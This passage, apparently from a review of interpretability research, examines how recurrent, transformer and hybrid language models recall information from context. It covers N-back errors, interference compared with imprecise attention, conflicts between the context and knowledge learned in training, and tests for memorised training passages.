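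A low score can also reflect poor training. The learning rate sets the size of each training update, and Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range that an earlier study had missed. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models for 35 combinations of architecture and width, or roughly six learning rates for each. H3 and Hyena might therefore have done better with a finer search, although Hyena stayed well behind transformers at small widths even when Okpekpe and Orvieto tuned it carefully.

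Changing one component can help identify why a model fails. Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer transformer scored 2%, but its score rose to 99% when they added a convolution to its attention keys. Adding the convolution to the queries instead left the score at 2%. The missing step was linking each value to the key before it, as in Olsson and colleagues' experiment with modified keys.

### When the key and value are not adjacent

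In ordinary language, related words can be far apart. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which a model should complete with "John". They created the Associative Treecall (ATR) task to test this kind of recall. A random grammar generates strings in which each symbol except one has a "parent" some distance to its right, and the model must name a symbol's parent.

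Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on ATR at every width. With its convolutions intact, it again retrieved the answer within a single layer. When trained without them, it still learned the task, and the widest model gave the right answer a probability of 93%, compared with 92% for Based. Restoring activity at the value brought back most of this model's performance, so it had switched to the two-layer method that transformers use. Researchers can remove a component after training to test the mechanism a model already has, since a model trained without that component may learn a different mechanism.

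ATR controls less well for knowledge stored in the weights, because the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others. With a fifth of the possible pairings held out of training, the widest transformer scored 96% on familiar pairings and 68% on new ones. High ATR scores therefore partly reflect memorised pairings.

### What a fixed-size state can hold

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a fixed-size state limits how much a recurrent model can copy exactly. Once a recurrent model has read a string, its copy depends only on its state. If two strings leave it in the same state, it gives the same output for both, and at most one copy can be right. With |S| possible states and Dᴸ equally likely strings of length L from an alphabet of D letters,

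share copied correctly ≤ |S| / Dᴸ

A 10-bit state, for example, has 1,024 possible values. That is enough to distinguish the 676 two-letter strings in the English alphabet, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model could copy at most 5.8% of them. Each additional letter requires another 4.7 bits.

Real states are much larger. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Storing ten nouns from such a vocabulary takes only about 156 bits, so the counting argument does not explain why an LSTM kept only the gist of a short word list.

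Interference within the state can cause failures long before the counting limit. Koren and colleagues found that their simplified Mamba stores facts in a matrix H, by adding the product of each value vector v and key vector k. Multiplying H by a query q then gives

H q = Σ vₙ (kₙ · q)

If all the key vectors were perpendicular, only the matching fact would contribute. But a small state cannot give every word in a large vocabulary its own perpendicular direction, so the other facts add noise. For a single question, the researchers predict

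accuracy ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where D is the model's width, N is the state size per channel, F is the number of facts, V is the vocabulary size, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With D = 64, N = 16 and V = 1,024, the predicted accuracy is 97% for 16 facts and 44% for 64. Those 64 facts contain at most 1,280 bits, while the state has 2,048 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at normal precision. The model runs into trouble because its method of storage lets facts interfere, even though the state has ample room for them.

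The accuracy of trained linear models closely followed this formula. Full Mamba models, which have additional nonlinear steps, followed the same curve after the researchers adjusted one constant.

Training matters for copying too. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on random strings of up to 300 letters and found that transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. Okpekpe and Orvieto later showed that the network's depth and width make a large difference. With 150 million parameters, a 24-layer Mamba copied 16% of strings correctly, while a wider 12-layer Mamba copied them all.

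Recall in recurrent models also depends on whether the query comes before or after the string. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string followed by a sequence from it, and asked for the letters that came after that sequence in the string. Recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. The same kinds of model handled longer strings perfectly when the sequence came first, because they could detect it while processing the string and ignore the rest, so they had much less to remember.

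### Position and order in pretrained models

Pretrained models show a similar gap. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. But when asked for a number from a phone book with at least 70 entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

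In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three models that they classed as state-space models: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma. Each prompt repeated one token several times, with different random tokens after each occurrence, and ended with the repeated token. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, all seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had immediately followed the repeated one.

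Mistral was biased towards later occurrences and Falcon-Mamba towards earlier ones, while Gemma's bias moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern separated the transformers from the other models.

In a second test, five three-token episodes shared the same middle token, as in "B A H" and "C A F". The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, and the model had to predict the third. Most models favoured the right token, but Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for episodes near the end. According to the abstract, recall was weakest for episodes in the middle, but the detailed results mostly show better recall for later episodes, including in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

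Bajaj and colleagues ablated transformer heads with high induction scores. This reduced the probability of the following token more than ablating random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. The differences were small, with a median of 0.0035 percentage points, partly because the probabilities were low.

State-space models have no attention heads, so the researchers removed the channels (single dimensions of a layer's output) with the largest estimated effect on the right answer. The table shows how much the preference for the following token fell in the first test.

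| Model | Share of channels removed | Selected channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1% | 68% | −92% |
| Mamba | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 1% | 11% | 36% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| RecurrentGemma | 1% | −17% | 10% |
| RecurrentGemma | 5% | 68% | 43% |

A negative number means that the preference grew. The results of removing 5% of channels support the idea that a small set matters most for recall, but the results of removing 1% are erratic. The selection method also favours this conclusion. The channels were chosen for their effect on the right answer, so removing them should lower its probability whether or not they do any copying. The researchers call the channels only "functionally analogous" to induction heads.

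Recall in RecurrentGemma is weak evidence about recurrence because the model also contains attention layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) found that disabling attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval accuracy to zero.

### From small models to large hybrids

Many recent models are hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested two hybrids by having them read a text, then resetting either the attention store or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items with only the attention store, but scored zero with only the recurrent state.

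The recurrent state did carry other information. If the text was an instruction to answer only in French, the models mostly obeyed when they had only the recurrent state. When they had only the attention store, they could name the requested language but answered in English.

The recurrent state also produced errors typical of gist memory. After a list of words associated with "sleep", models with only this state often accepted "sleep" itself as a listed word, much as people do. When a list included "sunflower" and "moonlight", they often accepted "sunlight". Models with only the attention store rejected both "sleep" and "sunlight".

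Resetting one store creates a combination that never occurs normally, which could itself cause errors. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first text in the language requested by the second.

Models without attention can recall some exact items, so the zero score does not mean that recurrent states cannot hold them. In these hybrids, the two kinds of layer seem to have specialised during training. Recurrent layers still take part in exact recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) showed this with questions about dictionaries of eight pairs. In Qwen3.5-9B, a block of recurrent layers prepares the query that the next attention layer uses to find the right pair. Copying the block's final output from a prompt about one key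 into a prompt about another made the model answer the first question in 99% of cases. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in four hybrids.

This is compatible with the results from resetting the recurrent state, because the recurrent layers could still process the question and build a query from it.

When Zeng and colleagues removed the block from Qwen3.5-9B, the next attention layer's weight on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the block's role in this model. Removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in a smaller Qwen model and to zero in a small Granite model.

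As in the small models, linking or addressing an item in these hybrids can generally be a separate step from looking it up. It is less clear whether the details carry over. Arora and colleagues did not test whether a large Mamba trained on ordinary text also links pairs at the next key. Koren and colleagues found that pretrained Mamba-2 models recalled less as the number of facts grew, and that the model with the largest state retained the most. But they have not shown that their formula predicts how well such models handle ordinary language.

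## N-back errors examined from outside and inside

Language models do worse on the N-back task as N grows, and they often mistake lures, letters that repeat a recent one at the wrong distance, for matches. People show the same pattern. But a transformer doing the task still has every letter in its context, so its errors must arise when it retrieves the earlier letter or when it uses what it has retrieved.

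### Two explanations for the same errors

Suppose that the letters in a 2-back test are "r, t, k, r". The model should compare the last "r" with "t" and answer "no match". The first "r", three back, is a lure. The model could wrongly answer "match" in two ways:

- **Imprecise attention:** an attention head cannot separate "t" from its neighbours, so much of its weight falls on the first "r". The model then compares the last "r" with the wrong letter.
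- **Interference:** the head attends to "t", but traces of other recent letters mix with it inside the model. The trace of the first "r" tips the decision towards "match".

Imprecise attention and interference both predict false alarms on lures, especially lures next to the target. Both can also explain why performance declines as N grows, because a more distant position may be harder to single out, and more letters lie between it and the present. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate from behaviour alone, but they make different predictions about the inside of the model. If attention is imprecise, it should be off target when the model makes an error, and sharpening it should help. If interference is the cause, attention should be on target even when the answer is wrong, and removing the other letters should help more than sharpening attention.

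The case for imprecise attention comes from Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained very small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP blocks, on the N-back task alone. Accuracy fell as N rose from 1 to 6. During training, attention gradually gathered on the position N back, and a model was more accurate at positions where the target received more weight. They measured how widely attention was spread by its entropy:

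H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

An attention head that gives 90% of its weight to the target and 5% to each of its two neighbours has an entropy of 0.39. If it divides its weight equally among the three, the entropy is 1.10. Total entropy rose with N as accuracy fell.

This is a correlation, and diffuse attention could be a symptom of failing to learn the task. Most of the versions with more heads or a second layer were over 95% accurate at every N tested. Gong and Zhang interpreted the slight remaining decline as a sign that transformers have an inherent limit, but this decline is much smaller than the one in pretrained models. They also warned against direct comparisons with those models.

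### Overlapping representations

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) argues that interference limits working memory in language models. A diverse set of pretrained models did worse on working-memory tasks as load increased, and their errors were biased towards recent items. A two-layer transformer trained on the tasks solved them perfectly, so the transformer design does not impose this limit.

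The pretrained models represented several items in overlapping patterns of activity, so they had to suppress the irrelevant items to recover the target rather than simply copy it. For example, if the activity were 60% the pattern for "t" and 40% the pattern for "r" (invented figures), a later layer that detects "r" would get a positive signal even though the target was "t". Performance improved when Xiong and colleagues suppressed information about the content of the items, which is causal evidence that this information hurts performance.

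It does not show how the overlap arises. A head's output is a weighted average of what it attends to, so imprecise attention would also produce a mixture of letters and a bias towards neighbouring items. Average attention does not identify the cause either. As Gong points out, it peaks at the target with some weight on the neighbours, but an average cannot show where attention falls on the trials that a model gets wrong.

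### Fifteen models and their errors

Gong, who had helped propose the attention explanation, compared the two in October 2026. The study covered 15 pretrained models (seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and four Qwen2.5) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters, four of them lures. After each letter, the model had to predict "m" for a match or "-" for no match. The prompt always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so mistakes could not build up.

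Gong scored each model by the difference between the log probabilities of "m" and "-". A separate set of sequences fixed how large this difference had to be to count as "match". Performance was then measured as d′, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting both to standard deviations. At 2-back, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "match" to 88% of matches and 15% of non-matches:

d′ = z(0.88) − z(0.15) = 1.18 − (−1.04) ≈ 2.2

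A model that answered "match" equally often to both would score 0, whatever that rate was.

The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Model size helped much more when the task was easy. Qwen2.5-14B had the best 1-back score, 4.28, but scored only 1.15 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models accepted a median of 79% of the lures one step from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

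Hu and Lewis found that weaker models can end up doing an easier version of the task, so Gong checked which distance best explained each model's answers. The best-fitting distance differed from the task's distance in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them small models at 4-back or above. However, this check covers only rules with an exact distance. A model might instead answer "match" whenever the letter has occurred in the last few positions. The smallest GPT-2 behaved much as this rule would predict at 2-back, answering "match" to 96% of near lures and 93% of true matches.

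### Where attention falls on errors

Gong used activation patching to find the five attention heads in each model that mattered most for the task. Each line of the prompt contained one letter and its answer. The heads counted as on target if they attended to the target's line at least as much as to either neighbouring line. The table gives medians across models at 2-back to 4-back.

| Trial | Heads on target |
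|---|---|
| Match, answered correctly | 88–91% |
| Match, missed | 84–93% |
| Non-match, answered correctly | about 25% |
| Lure, wrongly accepted | 4–9% |

Imprecise attention does not easily explain the missed matches, because the heads were on target almost as often as when the model answered correctly. To locate the errors, Gong trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. On 41–57% of misses, attention was on target but the classifier already read "no match" from the outputs. On another 27–43%, it read "match", and later layers lost the right answer.

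Some models differed from the medians. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the heads were off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. The figures for GPT-2 Large were 72% and 54%, but Gong left that model out of the medians because its main heads attended to none of the three lines. Misses are also the less common failure. At 2-back, the models typically missed about one match in eight but accepted four in five near lures.

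On the lure errors, the heads usually attended to the lure. They seem to attend by content, to wherever the current letter appeared before, so this pattern does not necessarily indicate imprecise attention. The earlier copy of the letter is the target on match trials and the lure on lure trials. The low figure for correctly answered non-matches fits this account and shows that a model can attend elsewhere and still answer correctly.

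A head that finds the first "r" in "r, t, k, r" may be working normally. The model still has to account for that "r" being three letters back instead of two. Whether an error comes from finding the letter or from using what was found depends partly on whether the model has information about the distance.

### Distance information that the answer barely reflects

To test this, Gong trained a linear probe to distinguish matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. In both cases the letter has appeared before, so they differ only in how far back it appeared. Gong measured the probe's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random match higher than a random lure, so chance is 0.5.

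| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe, at the best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The probe was at chance on the input to the first layer, which contains only the current letter, so the network's layers must have computed the distance. The information was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. Even among lures that the models had wrongly accepted, the probe identified a median of 95% as lures at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.

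The result was weaker for GPT-2. At 3-back, the probe identified only 53–69% of the lures that the four GPT-2 models accepted, so much of the distance information may have been missing or hard to read on those trials. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-14B's own preference scored 0.81 at 2-back, so the model made considerable use of distance, though less than the probe showed was possible.

The probe results are evidence against the idea that models accept lures because they have no record of where the matching letter was, but they do not show that later layers could easily have used this information.

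### Sharpening attention and removing letters

Gong then altered the models' activity at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back. Gong sharpened attention by dividing the attention scores of the three most important heads by 0.67 before softmax, which increases the differences between the scores.

To remove interference, the study first located letter identity in the residual stream. It averaged the activity for each of the 20 letters used and subtracted the overall mean. The 20 resulting patterns sum to zero, so they span only 19 dimensions. At every layer, the study then halved what each earlier letter contributed in those dimensions, sparing only the target:

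h → h − ½ · (the letter-identity part of h − μ)

Here h is the activity and μ is the mean. This blurs which letter occupied each position but leaves information about the positions themselves.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the identity of letters other than the target | +0.60 |
| Do the same with 19 random dimensions | −0.03 |
| Reduce the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |
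| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Replace the outputs of ten random heads with their averages | 0.00 |

The figure for the target's identity covers only 2-back and 3-back. The smallest Pythia model was an exception to the last row. Replacing random heads lowered its d′ by more than 1 at both 2-back and 3-back, so the ablation was not very specific in that model.

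Blurring the other letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, mainly by reducing false alarms from a median of 23% to 9%. The hit rate hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2-back, false alarms fell from 15% to 4% and hits rose from 88% to 91%, which increased d′ from about 2.2 to 3.1. Gong also repeated the intervention of Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers. The median gain was 0.11.

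Sharpening attention barely helped any model. When Gong adjusted all of a model's heads together, slightly more diffuse attention gave the best result in 19 of 30 cases, and sharper attention in only two.

The large gap between +0.60 and +0.05 does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because blurring the other letters should help under either one. If attention falls on the first "r" by mistake, the model is less likely to report a match when that "r" is no longer clearly an "r". The blurring also applies at every layer, so it affects the keys that heads use to find letters and may move attention away from the lure.

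Sharpening gives more weight to whichever position already scores highest. If the lure scores 3 and the target 2 (invented figures), the lure gets 73% of the weight they share before sharpening and about 82% after. The tiny benefit from sharpening is therefore good evidence that diffuse attention is not the main problem, but weaker evidence that the heads are choosing the right position. A more direct test would move attention from the lure to the target without changing the letters.

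### A simple model of the decision

Gong explains the order of these effects with a model in which the preference for "match" is the sum of three things: a signal for whether the current letter equals the target, content from the other letters, and noise. Then

d′ = (S + B) / √(V_other + V_noise)

S is the difference between matches and non-matches due to the signal. B is the difference due to the other letters, and it is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". V_other and V_noise are the variances due to the other letters and the noise.

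As an invented example, suppose S is 3, B is −1 and both variances are 1. Halving the content of the other letters halves B and divides their variance by four. Sharpening removes only the unwanted content that comes through the sharpened heads, say 5% of the total.

| | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3 − 1) / √(1 + 1) | 1.41 |
| 5% of other content removed | (3 − 0.95) / √(0.90 + 1) | 1.49 |
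| 50% of other content removed | (3 − 0.5) / √(0.25 + 1) | 2.24 |

Interference can therefore do a lot of damage even if each head carries little of it. The model also explains why removing random dimensions had no effect. Nineteen random dimensions out of 512 contain on average less than 4% of a letter's content, measured by squared length, and even less in wider networks.

It fits less well in two other respects. First, removing all of the other letters' content should work best, giving a d′ of 3 in this example, but in the real models full removal helped less than half-strength removal. Second, the argument that sharpening can remove very little assumes that the heads already attend mostly to the target, and they don't when models accept lures.

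### Why one layer struggles and two are enough

Small transformers make it possible to work out exactly when attention limits the task. Consider a model with a single attention layer whose output goes straight to the decision, with no residual stream and no MLP block. Each letter adds some amount u to the preference for "match", and attention takes the weighted average:

r = Σ aⱼ uⱼ

Suppose that the head always attends to exactly the right places, with half its weight on the current letter and half on the target. With only two letters, "k" and "t", there are four cases:

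| Current letter | Target | Preference for "match" |
|---|---|---|
| k | k | u(k) |
| t | t | u(t) |
| k | t | ½u(k) + ½u(t) |
| t | k | ½u(k) + ½u(t) |

The average preference is the same for the two matches as for the two non-matches for any values of u, so no threshold can accept both matches and reject both non-matches. When Gong imposed this fixed attention pattern on 720 trained one-layer models, d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero.

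A one-layer model can detect a match only if its attention weights change when two letters are equal. It might attend more to the target when the target repeats the current letter. But a lure also repeats the current letter, so the model can distinguish it from a target only by its position. If the target's position score is δ higher than its neighbour's, a neighbour containing the same letter as the target gets e^−δ times the target's weight. This is about 14% when δ is 2 and 2% when δ is 4.

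In the 300 one-layer models that Gong analysed this way, the margin did not shrink steadily as N grew. It averaged 4.5 at 1-back, 6.7 at 5-back and 3.6 at 6-back, and it had almost no correlation with lure errors or d′. These results count against imprecise attention as the cause of the decline, since it should shrink the margin as N grows and make models with smaller margins accept more lures.

d′ correlated at 0.62 with how much attention to the target changed between matches and non-matches. At 1-back, every model gave a matching target more attention than a non-matching one. At 6-back, only 18% did, and the rest gave it less. Sharpening the attention lowered d′ at 1-back from 2.70 to 2.20, because these models also use the weight on other positions in the calculation.

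So poor separation of neighbouring positions does not explain the decline in performance as N increases, even in the kind of model that inspired the attention explanation. Competition for attention still seems to matter, because performance was higher and fell less with N when the attention weights no longer had to sum to 1, or when the head could attend only to its highest-scoring positions.

A second layer avoids the problem:

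1. A head in the first layer attends to the position N back, whatever letter is there, and copies that letter into the residual stream at the current position.
2. The current position now holds both letters, so the second layer, or an MLP block, can compare them directly.

When N = 1, the copying step is the same operation that a previous-token head performs. Two-layer models with a residual stream and learned position information reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N. A d′ of 6.4 corresponds to a hit rate of about 99.93% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.07%.

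The copying step needs a head that can pick out one exact distance. As expected, models failed if they had no position information or if their position scores simply favoured nearer letters. They also failed at 1-back, which the theory had not predicted for models that favour nearer letters.

The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, enough for this method, so their poor scores must reflect what they learned in training. Predicting ordinary text may rarely require comparing a word with the one exactly four back, though neither Gong nor Xiong and colleagues established that this is the cause.

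Too little storage can cause a similar decline. Gong trained LSTMs on the n-back task, and as N rose, d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 in one with a 32-number state, while one with 512 numbers stayed almost perfect. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) notes, about a different recall task, that a curve resembling a human limit does not establish a human-like memory architecture.

### Larger models and other tasks

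The heads that Gong identified matter less in larger models. Averaging out the top ten lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B, which seems to spread the task over more heads. An explanation based on a few heads may therefore not apply to models larger than Qwen2.5-14B.

The benefit of blurring the other letters grew with model size. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, better than the model's normal score of 2.42 at 2-back. Blurring is not a practical way to improve a model, because the experimenter has to specify which letter is the target, and finding the target is part of the task.

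All of these tests used random letters. Gong found a similar decline when chat models received one letter per turn, but ran the internal tests only with the line-by-line format and correct earlier answers. Comparing the results with those from other tasks is therefore useful.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the first key's word. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong word from the set of possible answers, a linear probe could recover the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the prompt restated the correct assignment near the question. Like the N-back models, it had usable information about the answer on many of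 the trials it got wrong.

Guo and colleagues found the same gap when models had to report the latest value of a variable that had changed several times. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, probes assigned the current value an average probability of 85%, compared with 3–6% with shuffled labels.

In that task, however, attention appears to cause the errors. After adjusting for prompt length, the share of Qwen's attention that went to old values was 19 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of these errors, compared with 9% when random heads were removed. Redirecting attention to the current value, without blurring the other values, corrected most old-value errors in several model families.

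A difference between the tasks could explain this. To report a value, a model only has to copy what it attends to, so attending to an old value leads directly to a wrong answer. In the N-back task, the model must find an earlier copy of the letter and also judge whether it was the right distance away. The interventions differed too. Guo and colleagues moved attention to the correct item, whereas Gong only sharpened it around the positions that the heads already attended to most.

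## Telling memory for context from memory for training text

The letters in an N-back test are random, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. With ordinary text, a correct prediction may come from the context or from the weights. For example, a model may complete "To be, or not" with "to be" because those words appear earlier in the sentence or because it memorised the line in training.

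Repeat surprisal does not separate memory for context from memory for training text. If a prompt contains the Gettysburg Address twice and the model memorized the speech in training, its surprisal is low even on the first copy, say 0.3 bits per word, and might fall to 0.2 on the second (invented figures). Repeat surprisal is then 0.2/0.3, or 67%, which looks like poor recall even if the model could copy the speech perfectly from the context.

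### Keeping training out of the test

Researchers use several controls to stop the weights from supplying the answer, and each leaves a different gap.

| Control | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary lists | The model learned this sequence in training | It favours common words, or finds any second list easier |
| Invented people | It learned facts about the person | It guesses details from general patterns |
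| Text written after training | It learned this text | It knows similar facts or phrases from older text |

The word-list study used new lists so that the model would not already know them from training. *K-Bench* (2026) uses 5,000 invented people for the same reason, since a model may already have learned details about real ones. Even invented details can be guessable. An email address often contains its owner's name, while a driver's licence number gives fewer clues, so *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested both.

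*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) used text newer than its models' training data. The text defined things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. This control works only if researchers know when the training data ends.

A fourth control is to ask the question without the context. If the model still answers correctly, it can answer from its training alone.

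### When the context contradicts training

A conflict test uses a context that contradicts learned knowledge, rather than excluding that knowledge. For example, the prompt states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. If the model answers "Warsaw", the answer must come from training, while "London" almost certainly comes from the context.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. They also counted how often each name occurred in Pythia's training text. The more often a country occurred, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also less likely to repeat a common false capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models gave the real capital more often, starting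 with the most common countries.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Larger models again tended to rely more on training, but a country's frequency had a clear effect in only 17 of the 31. It had none in the two largest Qwen3 models. These were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, so they may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well. Or the frequency estimates, which came from a general collection of text, may not match Qwen's undisclosed training data.

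The study also tested each question without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they were not overriding an answer they could otherwise have given. Most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name the capitals, so for them the false statements in the capital test conflicted with answers learned in training.

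The wording of the question could reverse the result. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital in the original question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A score from one wording therefore does not measure how strongly a model prefers its context in general.

If a model repeats "London" after the statement "The capital of Poland is London", that doesn't show that it treats the statement as true. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model answered "London" about as often as before, so it may have been copying the city name. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the rate fell by 42 percentage points.

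The distance between the statement and the question also had uneven effects. Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital in 29% of cases when the statement came immediately before the question, and in 93% when 128 tokens about plant cells separated them. The researchers point out that this increase is hard to explain with induction heads that favour recent text. The same filler had the opposite effect in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

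Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent false passage of about 120 tokens increased the share of false answers in all 31 models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on questions it could answer from training fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible false information.

Frequency may also be the wrong property to measure. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to the context better than its popularity did. Models resisted the context more on changeable facts, the ones most likely to need updating from it.

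### Attention heads that shift the balance

To find out what determines which answer the model gives, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head directly added to the logit of the real capital relative to the false one. In Pythia-1.4B, they selected one "memory head" that favoured the real capital and one "in-context head" that favoured the false one. They then multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant and reran the test.

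Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86% and lowered the share of real ones from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of frequency. Strengthening the memory head had a smaller effect, raising the share of real capitals only to 50%.

Multiplying a head's output by a negative number reverses its effect rather than just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the logit of "Warsaw" relative to "London" (an invented figure), multiplying its output by −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that this head can change which answer the model gives, but not that it normally determines the answer. The head also seemed specialised, since the words it promoted most were largely geographical. On a dataset with other kinds of fact, the same adjustment reduced both learned and in-context answers and produced more invalid ones.

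Even on capitals, a head's role depends on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma 2B one at a time. They picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, two of these four removals lowered that probability. Removing one head changed it by +0.13 with the sentence and −0.17 with the passage.

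When interventions were combined, their effects did not reliably add up either. With the coherent false passage, the real answer had a probability of 0.03. The best single intervention raised it to 0.12 and the best three together to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that altering early heads changes the input to later heads, and therefore what those heads do. Their method selects heads that help across several kinds of conflict, records those heads' outputs in a normal run, and adds scaled copies of the outputs in a second run. It could make models give the real answer in most cases, even after a coherent false passage.

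### Testing for memorised passages

Models can also reproduce long passages from their training text. The standard behavioural test gives a model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact original words. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, using 50 tokens as the opening and requiring the next 50 to match. The model always chose its most likely next token, and it passed on 442 of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data.

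A model prompted with the opening of a training passage usually cannot copy the continuation from the prompt. Repetitive passages are an exception, because the opening may already contain what follows. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) excluded these passages, along with computer code, which often contains standard phrases.

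Requiring an exact match is also strict. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact continuation has a probability of 14%, but two near-copies bring the total to 36%. Small numerical differences can matter too. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce exact continuations for 10–20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised, although the model still got nearly all the individual tokens right.

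A correct continuation can still be a guess, since a model that knows many legal notices may complete one it has never seen. The counterfactual test addresses this by comparing models trained with and without the passage:

counterfactual memorisation = mean accuracy with the passage − mean accuracy without it

One test compares how accurately models continue a text when they are trained with and without it. In an invented example, models trained on a legal notice continue it with 90% accuracy and models trained without it reach 85%, a difference of 5 points. For an unusual letter, the figures are 90% and 10%, a difference of 80 points. Accuracy on the letter therefore depends heavily on its presence in the training data, while accuracy on the notice does not. The test requires training many models, which makes it impractical for the largest ones.

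A comparison that takes less compute uses one model and two sets of texts, only one of which was in its training data. *Apertus* (2025) makes this comparison for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained without scoring selected tokens, to prevent memorisation. When the models continued texts they had seen up to 128 times, their output overlapped with the originals no more than when they continued unrelated books. Unlike the counterfactual test, this comparison could be misleading if one set of texts is naturally easier to predict.

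### Locating a memorised passage

Stoehr and colleagues first looked for the words that trigger recall by replacing tokens in a paragraph's opening one at a time. In one paragraph, replacing "email" made the model get 45 of the 50 tokens in the continuation wrong, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. On average, however, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others.

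They then calculated gradients, which measure how much the loss on the continuation would change if each weight changed slightly. For memorised paragraphs, the gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out, and it attended mostly to rare words. The researchers suggest that the model might use a paragraph's rare words to look it up. But the head favoured rare words across the whole set of paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorised, so it may have a more general function.

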